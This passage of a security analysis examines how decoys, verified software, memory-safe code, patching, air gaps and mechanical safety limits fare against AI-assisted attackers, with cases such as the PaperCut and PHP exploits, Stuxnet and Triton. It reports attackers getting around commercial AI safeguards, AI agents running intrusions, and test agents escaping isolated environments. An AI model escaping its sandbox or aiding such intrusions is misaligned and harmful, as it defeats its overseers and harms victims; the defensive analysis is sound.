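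Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys and admits its bias, argues the opposite. Attackers have to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads, it says, so a model that is very good at attacking will be hard to train out of falling for decoys. According to hrbrmstr, an earlier Tracebit test found that merely telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply cut their success. If that holds up, decoys can help even when attackers know about them, because suspicious attackers waste effort or leave real targets alone.

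The argument about exploration doesn't apply to an attacker who already has a way in. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set a small AI model against a test server that leaked a real password-like key. In two sessions with decoys nearby, the model used the leaked key to copy the protected records and never touched a decoy. In 60 further sessions, another small model copied the records in all 20 where the leak remained, but in none of the 20 where he closed the leak or the 20 where he replaced the leaked key with a fake one. The fake key prevented no more copying than closing the leak did, but it let the server identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

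In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Defenders who use decoys assume that honest users will leave them alone. As companies give more routine work to AI agents, that assumption will become less reliable, and an alarm will be weaker evidence of an attack.

### What makes a detector last

Cordeiro's attackers could recognize decoys because imitations differ from the real thing. A decoy lasts longer if it is identical to the real thing and only a secret distinguishes them. For example, a website could store 20 passwords for each account, 19 of them fake, and keep the list of real ones on a separate machine. A thief who steals the passwords and can't tell them apart will trigger an alarm on 95% of first tries, however clever the thief is. This method, which Ghifiardi mentions, is known as honeywords,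 and it requires fakes that look like passwords people choose. If the real one is a birthday and the others are random letters, an attacker who knows people's habits will pick it out, as Markert and colleagues' simulated attacker did with PINs.

Secret keys can also make it unnecessary to judge a message. If a company's payment system accepts only instructions with a valid digital signature, an attacker cannot move money by imitating the director's writing, even perfectly. The attacker has to steal the key or persuade the director to sign.

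Some attacks must leave a trace whatever form they take. A thief has to move a stolen database out of the building or off the network. If a server may send out no more than one gigabyte a day without approval, copying a terabyte takes about 1,000 days, however well the thief disguises the traffic. Similarly, an attacker can change a toxin's sequence, but the protein must still be toxic to cause harm. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for screening proteins by what they do, because working proteins have to meet physical and chemical requirements that a model can learn, and suggests starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues agree that screeners need to move in this direction but write that no such system is ready for use.

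Limiting an attacker's tries weakens the search described earlier. If 3% of variants pass a detector, an attacker who can test 100 in private has a 95% chance of finding one that does. If the defender cuts the attacker off after three tries, the chance is about 9%, provided the attacker can't come back under another name. Fast response helps enforce such a limit. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's request about a third of a second after the attacker logged in to a decoy, while another client completed all of its 100 requests. The DNA-screening team limits what attackers can learn by keeping its detailed test data private and letting researchers apply for access. That protection is closer to obscurity and would end if the data leaked.

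Under a rule that requests must be confirmed through a second channel, an employee who gets an urgent call from the finance director hangs up and dials the number in the company directory. She doesn't have to decide whether the voice is real, so a better voice clone doesn't help the caller. This works only if the directory is correct, the attacker hasn't diverted the phone line, and she follows the rule under pressure. Hackenburg's results are a reason to worry about the last condition, and to have the payment system enforce the rule so that nobody can talk her out of it.

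### When better detectors keep up

Defenders can use AI too, and sometimes they stay ahead. The updated DNA software caught variants that the old software had missed. Whether this continues depends partly on how much forgeries differ from genuine items. That difference limits how far the share of forgeries a detector flags can exceed the share of genuine items it flags, however intelligent the detector is. If AI-written invoices become so realistic that this limit is 5 percentage points, a detector that catches half of them must also flag at least 45% of the genuine ones.

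Better detectors therefore help most where a harmful item has to differ from a harmless one. Malicious programs and toxins have to differ in what they do, but a fraudulent email can match an honest one word for word, so *d* for its text can fall to zero. The fraudulent email still differs in where it came from and where the money goes, which signatures and callbacks can check.

Who tests first also matters. Wittmann and Eric Horvitz wrote an initial report on the DNA problem in October 2023, and the *Science* paper appeared two years later, after the team had deployed its updates. The team found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, and only a limited number of companies had to install the fix. Antivirus companies usually face attackers who have already tested their malware against the current antivirus software, and updates to that software have to reach millions of machines.

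Human judgment is much harder to update than a detector. Coaching improved the debaters in Hackenburg's experiment by one point, or a few at most, which could not be distinguished from chance, and a new AI model can spread faster than any training course. If AI reviewers make the judgments instead, as they largely did for code at He's company, they can all be updated at once. But if anyone can buy the model used as the reviewer, a saboteur can keep submitting flawed code to it in private until it finds nothing wrong. Keeping outsiders from using the reviewer prevents this, though a saboteur who guesses which model it runs on can still practice on a similar one.

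## Field record: encrypted, verified, memory-safe and patched software

Detectors and human reviewers do worse as forgeries improve. Encryption, verified software and memory-safe languages should hold up better, and all three have been used long enough to show how they fail. Patching has a longer record, which includes the first large attacks run by AI agents.

### How encryption has failed

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. A laptop and a router that share a password use a four-message handshake to agree on a fresh key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

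Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2's protection in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). The third message of the handshake tells the laptop to start using the key. Radio messages often get lost, so the router resends this one if it gets no answer. When that happened, the laptop installed the same key again, which reset a counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. An attacker within radio range could block the laptop's answers and make it encrypt two packets in the same way. This exposes their contents, just as using a one-time pad twice does.

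The theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key. The Stanford model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not when they install it. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with an update that stops devices from resetting the counter. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) proved the repaired design secure in a model that includes the counters.

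SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a key, was meant to resist quantum computers but had a mathematical flaw. In July 2022, NIST kept it as a candidate for a standard. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which broke the 2011 scheme on which SIKE was built. At a setting meant to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, their program found SIKE's secret key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The strongest setting took less than a day, so longer keys would not have helped. SIKE published some extra information about each secret so that both sides could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to work back from this information to the secret.

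Little real traffic depended on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some browser connections in 2019, but paired it with an established algorithm. Other new schemes have failed too. Daniel Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) found that about half of the 69 schemes that entered NIST's competition in 2017 had since fallen below their intended strength. But nobody has published a practical attack on the full AES cipher since it became a standard in 2001. Cryptographic assumptions therefore have very different records, and one that has survived decades of attacks by many people deserves more trust than a recent one.

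Most failures in everyday use come from bad code. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include its secret key. The programmers had forgotten to check that a request's stated length matched its actual length. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 published flaws. In 83% of them an application had misused a cryptography library, and the rest were in the libraries. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) looked only at libraries and traced 37% of the flaws to memory errors and 27% to errors in the cryptography.

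People found all of these flaws without AI. WPA2's flaw had been in the standard for 13 years, SIKE's had existed since 2011, and Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for two years. More able attackers would probably have found them sooner. The attack on SIKE connected a new scheme to an old theorem from another branch of mathematics, and AI systems trained on a wide range of work in both fields may be good at finding such connections. Flaws in code are the easiest for AI to find. The security company Aisle says its AI system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed in one release in January 2026.

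### Bug hunts in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its central part preserves the meaning of the program it translates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results, since a compiler that disagrees with the rest is probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used free compilers.

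They also found a few bugs in CompCert. Some were in its unverified front end, which prepares the C code for the verified part. Others arose because the developers' model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After the developers fixed these bugs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and never again found it producing wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true. Random testing makes an enormous number of attempts but uses no skill, so the result covers one component of *c* well and the others hardly at all.

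In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems that coordinate data across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others gave clients wrong answers. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. They found no bugs in the code that the proofs covered.

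The US military's research agency DARPA tested verified software against hired attackers in a program called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). At the start, the attackers easily took control of a small drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software around verified components, and did the same for Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter that runs on seL4. Kevin Hartnett reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that the attackers had six weeks with the helicopter's computer and full control of the part that ran the camera, but could not get from there to the flight controls.

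An attacker with a user's account on an ordinary Linux machine has a similar starting point, and OpenAI's agents went from there to full control 948 times. The tests aren't equivalent, because the helicopter's attackers were people with limited time, and Linux does far more than seL4. But the helicopter's engineers needed to prove only that the camera's software couldn't reach anything important, without having to prove anything about that software itself.

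*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent and automatic testing tools to search for bugs in a data compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the program through an unverified part. Yang and Fonseca had also found errors outside the verified code. The runtime error affects more than this program because it weakens every proof that assumes the runtime is correct.

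These searches all covered small programs, and failing to find a bug a few times doesn't prove that none exists. Still, random tests, expert readers, hired attackers and an AI agent all found errors outside the proofs and none inside. For verified software, δ has mostly come from a short list of places that defenders can also inspect.

### Android's move to a memory-safe language

Google has published the longest record of how memory-safe languages affect a large product. In 2019 it began writing more of Android's new code in these languages, mostly Java, Kotlin and Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ code in place.

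| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's flaws | Number of memory flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | Fewer than 50 |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

The number of memory flaws fell along with their share, so the smaller share doesn't merely reflect an increase in other kinds of flaw. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google, in *Rust in Android* (2025), puts the rate in Android's Rust code at about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single flaw in roughly five million lines, but even a rate 50 times higher would be far below the C and C++ rate. The flaw was in the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code that programmers have exempted from Rust's checks. Google caught it before release, and another protection would have kept attackers from using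 it.

Google did not rewrite the old code and argues that it didn't have to. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert explain that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people find and fix them. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. On this view, a company gains most by using a memory-safe language for new code.

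AI may weaken this argument. The estimate counts only the flaws that people found with the tools of the time. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, and the PHP flaws of October 2026 were in code from 2012. If old code holds many flaws that only stronger models can find, Android's old C and C++ code is less safe than its age suggests. The reduction in new flaws would still hold, since no model can find memory errors that the language prevented.

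### Finding flaws and fixing them

Developers can also remove flaws one by one. Mozilla shipped its 271 Firefox fixes in a single release (McClellan, 2026, *The Mythos security story is only half told*). Nobody knows how many flaws remain. If the search found nine-tenths of what a similar attacker could find, about 30 are left, but if it found half, another 271 are. Mozilla can repeat the search with each new model, and Firefox updates itself, so even users who ignore updates get most of the benefit.

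Few other products are in this position. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. McClellan writes that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned more than 130 of its products and published 26 fixes in a month, when it normally publishes fewer than five. But by the May 2026 update, the developers responsible for the code had patched only a small fraction of the 10,000 flaws.

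Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026) gives a later count for the open-source programs that Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic's models had found 6,157 flaws in them, and by 2 October the company knew of fixes for 516, or about 8%. The true number of fixes may be higher, since maintainers don't always report them, and some of the flaws may turn out to be trivial. But if the 516 fixes took about six months, the rest would take more than five years at the same pace. According to Anthropic's own records, human review is the bottleneck.

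The 100-flaw model assumed that a defender fixes every flaw she finds. If she fixes only 8% of them, finding flaws helps her much less, and she has to keep the list of unfixed ones secret. Infobae reports that Google's monthly count of newly published software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers used only a small proportion of these, but the people who install patches have to guess which.

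### PaperCut and the speed of patching

Verizon's 2026 annual data breach report, as summarized by The Costa Rica News, found that exploited software flaws had become the most common way into the organizations it studied. The median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures describe 2025, so defenders were already taking longer to patch before the strongest models, such as Mythos Preview, arrived. In June 2026, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

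Attackers are much faster than that median. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that, among flaws with a published working demonstration, 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. Patching can't prevent some attacks. CrowdStrike's earlier report on 2025 found that attackers had used 42% of the exploited flaws before anyone disclosed them.

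Some attacks were this fast before AI. Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, recorded attempts to exploit the Heartbleed flaw from almost 700 sources, beginning less than 24 hours after it became public. Attackers needed only a short program to exploit it. AI makes more difference for flaws that used to take skilled work to exploit.

PaperCut, a program that manages printing for schools and offices, offers a rare comparison of how quickly attackers exploited patched flaws in 2023 and 2026. In March 2023 its maker fixed a serious flaw, and criminals began using it about five weeks later. On 27 August 2026 the company announced fixes for two new flaws. According to the security company GreyNoise, on 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the unpatched and patched versions. AI agents compared them to find what had changed, wrote exploits,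 tested them in a small practice network, and broke into a real server in Australia three hours and 55 minutes after the attacker had set up an empty workspace.

The next day, hundreds of agents attacked in parallel and broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. They ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so restrictions on the strongest American models did not prevent the attack. Within three days of starting, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half were in education.

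| How far the attacker got | Installations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected credentials, such as passwords | 280 | 64% |
| Extracted further secrets from the machine or network | 147 | 33% |
| Took control of the whole Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The last step failed much more often than the others, or the attacker didn't attempt it. GreyNoise attributes some of the resilience to basic precautions, and reports that a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attacker at least once. But the attacker also left many victims alone for days, so the 3% doesn't measure how well those networks were protected. Successful takeovers took between five and 144 minutes. Some of those networks still had Windows flaws from 2021. In others, the owner had installed PaperCut on the server that controls every account, or had given PaperCut that server's powers.

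Much of this would probably have happened without AI, only later. If the number of unpatched servers halves every 43 days, an attacker with AI agents who strikes after four days finds 94% still open, and one who takes five weeks, the delay in 2023, still finds 57%. The faster attacker finds about two-thirds more open servers. Xiao and colleagues' Windows results suggest that companies that patch quickly lose more of their protection.

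The agents weren't completely independent. GreyNoise notes that they stopped at one point to ask for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation of attacks on the same flaws, found files in which the AI kept track of finished work, obstacles and interruptions by its user. On 16 November Google described a more automatic system, called exploit_agent, whose configuration let it compare patches, write exploits and carry out steps of an attack without a person approving each one. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, investigators found stolen data on the same server, but Google did not show that every exploit worked or that every stage ran without people.

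### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the web programming language in Hacktron's test of AI models, could let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, found the first on 1 August 2026, two days after he started looking. He chose where to search, and an OpenAI model read the code. Infobae reports that Calif told the PHP developers on 11 August and that the patches came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

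Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that a small group of PHP developers had discussed the underlying error since 2024 but hadn't thought it urgent. They debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on PHP, has one full-time employee and 14 contractors.

An attacker learned of the PHP flaws before the patch was ready. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, a guide to the flaws, says that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*, the foundation's director told Reuters that nobody had reported exploitation before the patch. Both accounts can be right if no attempt on a real server had succeeded by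 then.

After the patch, Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer support. Some of those machines can get the fix from their Linux supplier, but many can't. Yet about three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes one confirmed success, against a decoy server.

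The likely reason is that an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server. Hacktron's test suggests that this protection won't last against stronger models. Some break-ins may also still be undiscovered. The defense was also disruptive, since London's Metropolitan Police, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian government's cybersecurity site went offline as a precaution.

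Abler attackers and long-standing neglect both contributed to the PHP scare. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who call the steps needed to exploit the flaws "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Without AI, the flaws might have stayed harmless for years. But AI didn't cause the shortage of PHP developers or most users' reliance on old versions. PHP is written in C, and the flaws were memory errors in which it used data that was incomplete or already discarded. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented them, even for users who never update.

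### Intrusions run by AI agents

CrowdStrike has published the most detailed counts of attacks in which AI agents choose and carry out the steps themselves. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company saw about 45 in September 2026 and 126 in October by the 29th. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* summarizes a later report that intrusions involving AI agents were already three times as common in the second half of 2026 as in the first. On 3 December, Thoelcke's *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (2026) reported a claim to that effect by the company's chief executive, George Kurtz. That category is much broader, since it includes attacks in which AI only wrote an email.

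These numbers show a rise only in the attacks CrowdStrike detects, and the company sells protection against them. It is also unclear what it counts as one attack. In one campaign that began on 17 October, a Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used agents against more than 200 organizations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, which is more than CrowdStrike's total for the month, although it confirmed further activity by the attackers at only nine. Even so, the campaign is strong evidence of scale. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person at a keyboard issues up to 40 commands an hour, while these agents could exceed 1,500.

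Vapor Panda was already capable before it used agents, so AI mainly let it do more at once. AI has also helped people with little skill. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* describes four campaigns that CrowdStrike studied between May and August 2026. In one, an attacker in Indonesia with limited technical knowledge gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions, mostly from public collections. He sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but he broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies. In all four campaigns, the attackers got around the safeguards of commercial AI models.

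In another campaign, two agents attacked at least 15 health organizations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. One agent chose the next step and the other carried it out. When a defense blocked the first attempt, the agent changed its approach within 29 seconds, and 17 minutes later it had credentials from the server that controls the network's accounts. Blocking an attempt still helps if it gives someone enough time to respond, but 17 minutes is rarely enough.

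CrowdStrike concludes with moderate confidence that agents may be turning basic break-ins into a commodity, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026). The company learned the details from files the attackers had left in folders open to the internet, and more careful attackers may be harder to see. The cases support Murphy and Stone's view that attackers were short of labor. It's less clear how many victims had defenses that would have stopped an ordinary criminal. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, which summarizes reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that many of these attacks still succeed through basic security gaps.

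Intruders were already getting faster before agents became common. CrowdStrike found that their average time to move from the first machine to a second fell from nearly two hours in 2018 to 29 minutes in 2025, when most intrusions still had a person at the keyboard. Agents have shortened the whole operation. SiliconANGLE quotes Meyers on an agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

Such a pace also gives agents away, because no employee types 1,100 commands in an hour. An agent could hide by working at human speed, but it would lose much of its advantage and give defenders more time. That time helps only if defenders respond to alarms quickly, and people are often slow to do so. In September, attackers used two zero-days to enter a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that warns others about security flaws, and left the rest of the attack to AI agents.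 *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that the institute noticed within 19 minutes but took 19 hours to prepare its first response and another nine to contain the attack.

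## Case reports: air gaps and built-in safety limits in industrial plants

The Dutch institute took about 28 hours to contain its intruders. A chemical plant may not have that long, because an intruder who controls the machinery could wreck the plant or injure people much sooner. Many plants therefore rely on an air gap to keep intruders out and on safety equipment to limit the damage if one gets in.

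### How a plant is controlled

In a gas-fired boiler, for example, a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer that adjusts the gas valve many times a second. Operators watch the readings on screens in a control room. Engineers write the controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, the engineering workstation, and load it onto the controller from there. A separate protection system acts only if the pressure gets too high, in which case it shuts off the gas.

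According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an attack that breaks machinery has to work on three layers. It spreads through ordinary computers, changes what the controllers do, and exploits a physical weakness in the equipment. To burst a boiler, for example, an attacker has to reach the controller, keep the burner on, and defeat whatever would release the pressure.

The second layer often needs no software flaw, because controllers accept new programs from the workstation by design. Langner, a consultant on industrial control systems, writes that attackers prefer such features to bugs because no quick patch will remove them.

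### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in an operation that American officials later described to The New York Times. The plant enriched uranium gas in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which broke often. When one began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. This could raise the gas pressure in the rest, so each group of centrifuges had an exhaust valve to release the excess. Programmable controllers opened the exhaust valves based on sensor readings.

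Langner reconstructed two attacks from Stuxnet's code. The earlier one took over the controllers of this system, which Iran had built to protect its centrifuges, and used them to damage the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so operators saw nothing wrong and no alarms went off. Meanwhile it closed the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges and kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by making the pressure sensors misread.

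The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Rotors vibrate dangerously at certain speeds in between, and can break each time they pass through those speeds.

Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the damage is uncertain. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's program by two years and thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out without being noticed. He attributes more than half of the development cost to hiding the attack. Someone had submitted the earlier version to VirusTotal in 2007, but antivirus companies took six years to recognize it.

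Contractors probably carried Stuxnet across the air gap without knowing it. The earlier version needed someone to install it on a machine or open an infected file, perhaps from a USB stick. The later one copied itself between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks. The contractors' laptops had weaker security than the plant, and the guards let the contractors in because they had work to do there. The same laptops took Stuxnet to the contractors' other clients, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. In August 2010 Iran blocked Stuxnet's connection to the attackers' servers, but it could keep running without instructions.

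### What an air gap stops

ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of tools for attacking air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign, discovered by Park's company in December 2025, that also used removable drives.

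Researchers have shown in laboratories that an infected computer can leak data through sound, heat or radio waves. ESET found no confirmed case of this in a real attack. But isolated computers don't send reports to security companies, and several of the 17 sets of tools had been in use for years before anyone exposed them, so attackers may have used other methods that nobody has found.

Physics guarantees only a small part of an air gap's protection. A remote attacker, however able, can't send a command over a connection that doesn't exist. The rest depends on people's habits, such as which drives they plug in, whose laptops they allow, and whether anyone adds a cable to save a trip. Removing the USB ports replaces one of these habits with a physical limit. ESET calls this the "ultimate protection" but accepts that some organizations need the ports.

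People can also wrongly believe that a system is air-gapped. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from tests that the companies had meant to isolate. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that Meta had also disclosed an AI incident.

Even an air gap that people cross with USB drives slows an attacker down. On an ordinary network, an AI agent gets a reply to each command almost at once, but if a drive crosses the gap and comes back once a day, the attacker gets one reply a day. A 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's simulated company network, would then take about a month if each step depended on the previous reply. About half of the tools in ESET's review could only bring data out, so their operators could not send new instructions.

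The delay in getting replies across an air gap protects less against an abler attacker, who can write a program that needs fewer of them. Stuxnet's developers did so with detailed knowledge of the plant and, Langner believes, a full test copy of its centrifuges. An AI system that could make decisions inside the network might need less preparation. An air gap therefore limits an attacker's speed and number of attempts more than it limits the advantage of skill.

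### One-way links

Managers usually want to see a plant's readings in the office, which a complete air gap prevents. A one-way link, or data diode, makes this possible. In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the office end. The office end cannot send light, so data can travel only from the plant to the office. This holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the office. It assumes only that the hardware is what the seller claims, that someone installed it the right way round, and that no other connection exists.

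A one-way link doesn't stop a contractor from plugging in an infected laptop behind it. Langner therefore calls firewalls, one-way links and air gaps good in themselves but "not sufficient". The link also passes on false readings, so if malware inside the plant replays 21 seconds of normal data, the office will see normal data. A link that points outward gives a spy inside the plant a way to send out secrets. Some secret networks point the link inward instead, which prevents leaks but lets malware in.

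A one-way link also prevents remote repairs. A manufacturer that used to fix problems over the network now has to send someone. The owner will be tempted to add an ordinary connection for emergencies, and that connection would be the easiest way in for an attacker.

### Triton

In August 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to try to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Like the boiler's protection system, these controllers shut the process down when conditions become dangerous. They were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, which run a program like any other controller.

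The controllers also had a physical barrier, a key on the front panel that engineers have to turn to a "program" setting before anyone can change the controller's memory. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* quotes Schneider's Andrew Kling as saying that the plant had left the key in that setting and made the safety system reachable from the company's network. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes six controllers left in that setting and suggests that staff were lazy, since the walk from the control room took ten minutes.

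Schneider had an incentive to blame its customer, because the attackers also exploited a previously unknown flaw in its product. But Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that even with the flaw, the attackers needed the key to be in the "program" position. The key switch would probably have stopped them if the plant's staff had kept it out of that position.

After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key, lock it away, and raise an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. This shortens the time in which an attack can succeed, but engineers still have to turn the key occasionally. If they do so for one hour a month, an intruder who already controls the workstation can wait for that hour and add his changes to theirs. To prevent this, the engineers also have to check that the workstation is clean and that the program in the controller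 is the one they wrote.

The attack failed because the controllers shut the plant down, which *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes to a failed check on their own code. Fortune (2017) reports that the security company FireEye, which investigated, believed the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while learning how the system worked. More careful attackers might have stayed hidden, so the outcome is weak evidence of how the controllers would do against abler ones. In Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, Rob Lee of the security company Dragos says that the "logical next step" would be to disrupt a plant and its safety system together.

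### Limits that no message can change

A spring-loaded relief valve can protect a boiler without software, and an attacker who controls every computer in the plant can't change its spring. The spring holds a disc over an opening, and the pressure in the boiler pushes against the disc with a force equal to the pressure times the disc's area, *F* = *P* × *A*. With a disc of 10 square centimeters and a spring that pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens when the pressure is 10 bar above that of the air outside.

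Other devices use the same idea. A mechanical governor on a turbine has weights that swing outward as the shaft speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. A hard-wired trip is a switch in a machine's power circuit that opens when heat or pressure gets too high, cutting the power directly.

| Safety limit | What makes it act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable safety controller | A program compares sensor readings with a limit | Someone changes the program or falsifies the readings, or a part breaks |
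| Relief valve | Pressure overcomes a spring | Rust, a wrong setting, an opening too small for the flow |
| Mechanical governor | Spinning weights move outward | Wear, a wrong setting |
| Hard-wired trip | A switch opens the power circuit | Contacts stick, or a worker bypasses the switch |

The mechanical devices can fail, but how often they fail hardly depends on who the attacker is. If a relief valve sticks once in every 100 times the boiler needs it, it sticks that often against a highly capable attacker too. An attacker who kept raising the pressure would eventually find it stuck, but the valve is loud when it opens, so the staff should investigate after the first few times. A more capable attacker could also try to deceive the people who maintain the valve, for example by falsifying its inspection record.

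A mechanical limit prevents only the condition it was designed to prevent. If each centrifuge at Natanz had had a mechanical device that cut the power at 10% above normal speed, or 69,300 revolutions a minute, it would have stopped the run at 84,600. It would not have stopped the run that slowed the centrifuges down and sped them up again, because they never exceeded their normal speed. That run used an ordinary operation at a harmful moment, which a simple device can't distinguish from normal use.

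These limits also tend to protect equipment by stopping it, so an attacker who only wants the plant to stop can set them off. For a chemical plant, a shutdown is usually much better than an explosion, but for a power grid, a shutdown is what operators want to avoid.

### Restoring power by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers in their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Opening a breaker is a normal operation, so no safety limit prevented it. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled some of the remote-control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the grid by hand for weeks.

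An attacker on a network can't stop a person from pulling a lever, but the lever has to exist, and someone nearby has to know when it is safe to pull. Crews need paper diagrams, a way to talk to one another, and gauges that work without the compromised computers. There also have to be enough crews. If a company has 30 substations and each takes a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews can restore them all in three hours, while three crews need ten.

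Automation reduces a company's ability to run its equipment by hand. Companies install remote control partly so that they can employ fewer crews, and the workers who know the manual procedures eventually retire. Newer equipment may have no lever. Drills cost money and can interrupt service, so managers have reasons to skip them. Nobody notices the lost ability while the automatic system works. Ukraine's distributors still had staff who could operate the equipment by hand. A more modern grid may take longer to recover from the same attack, though its computers may also be harder to break into.

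### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, the fridges and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets began to heat up. Palo Alto Networks counted about 700 affected stores in France and, in early November, more than 100 affected sites in at least ten other European countries, according to Eurasia Review.

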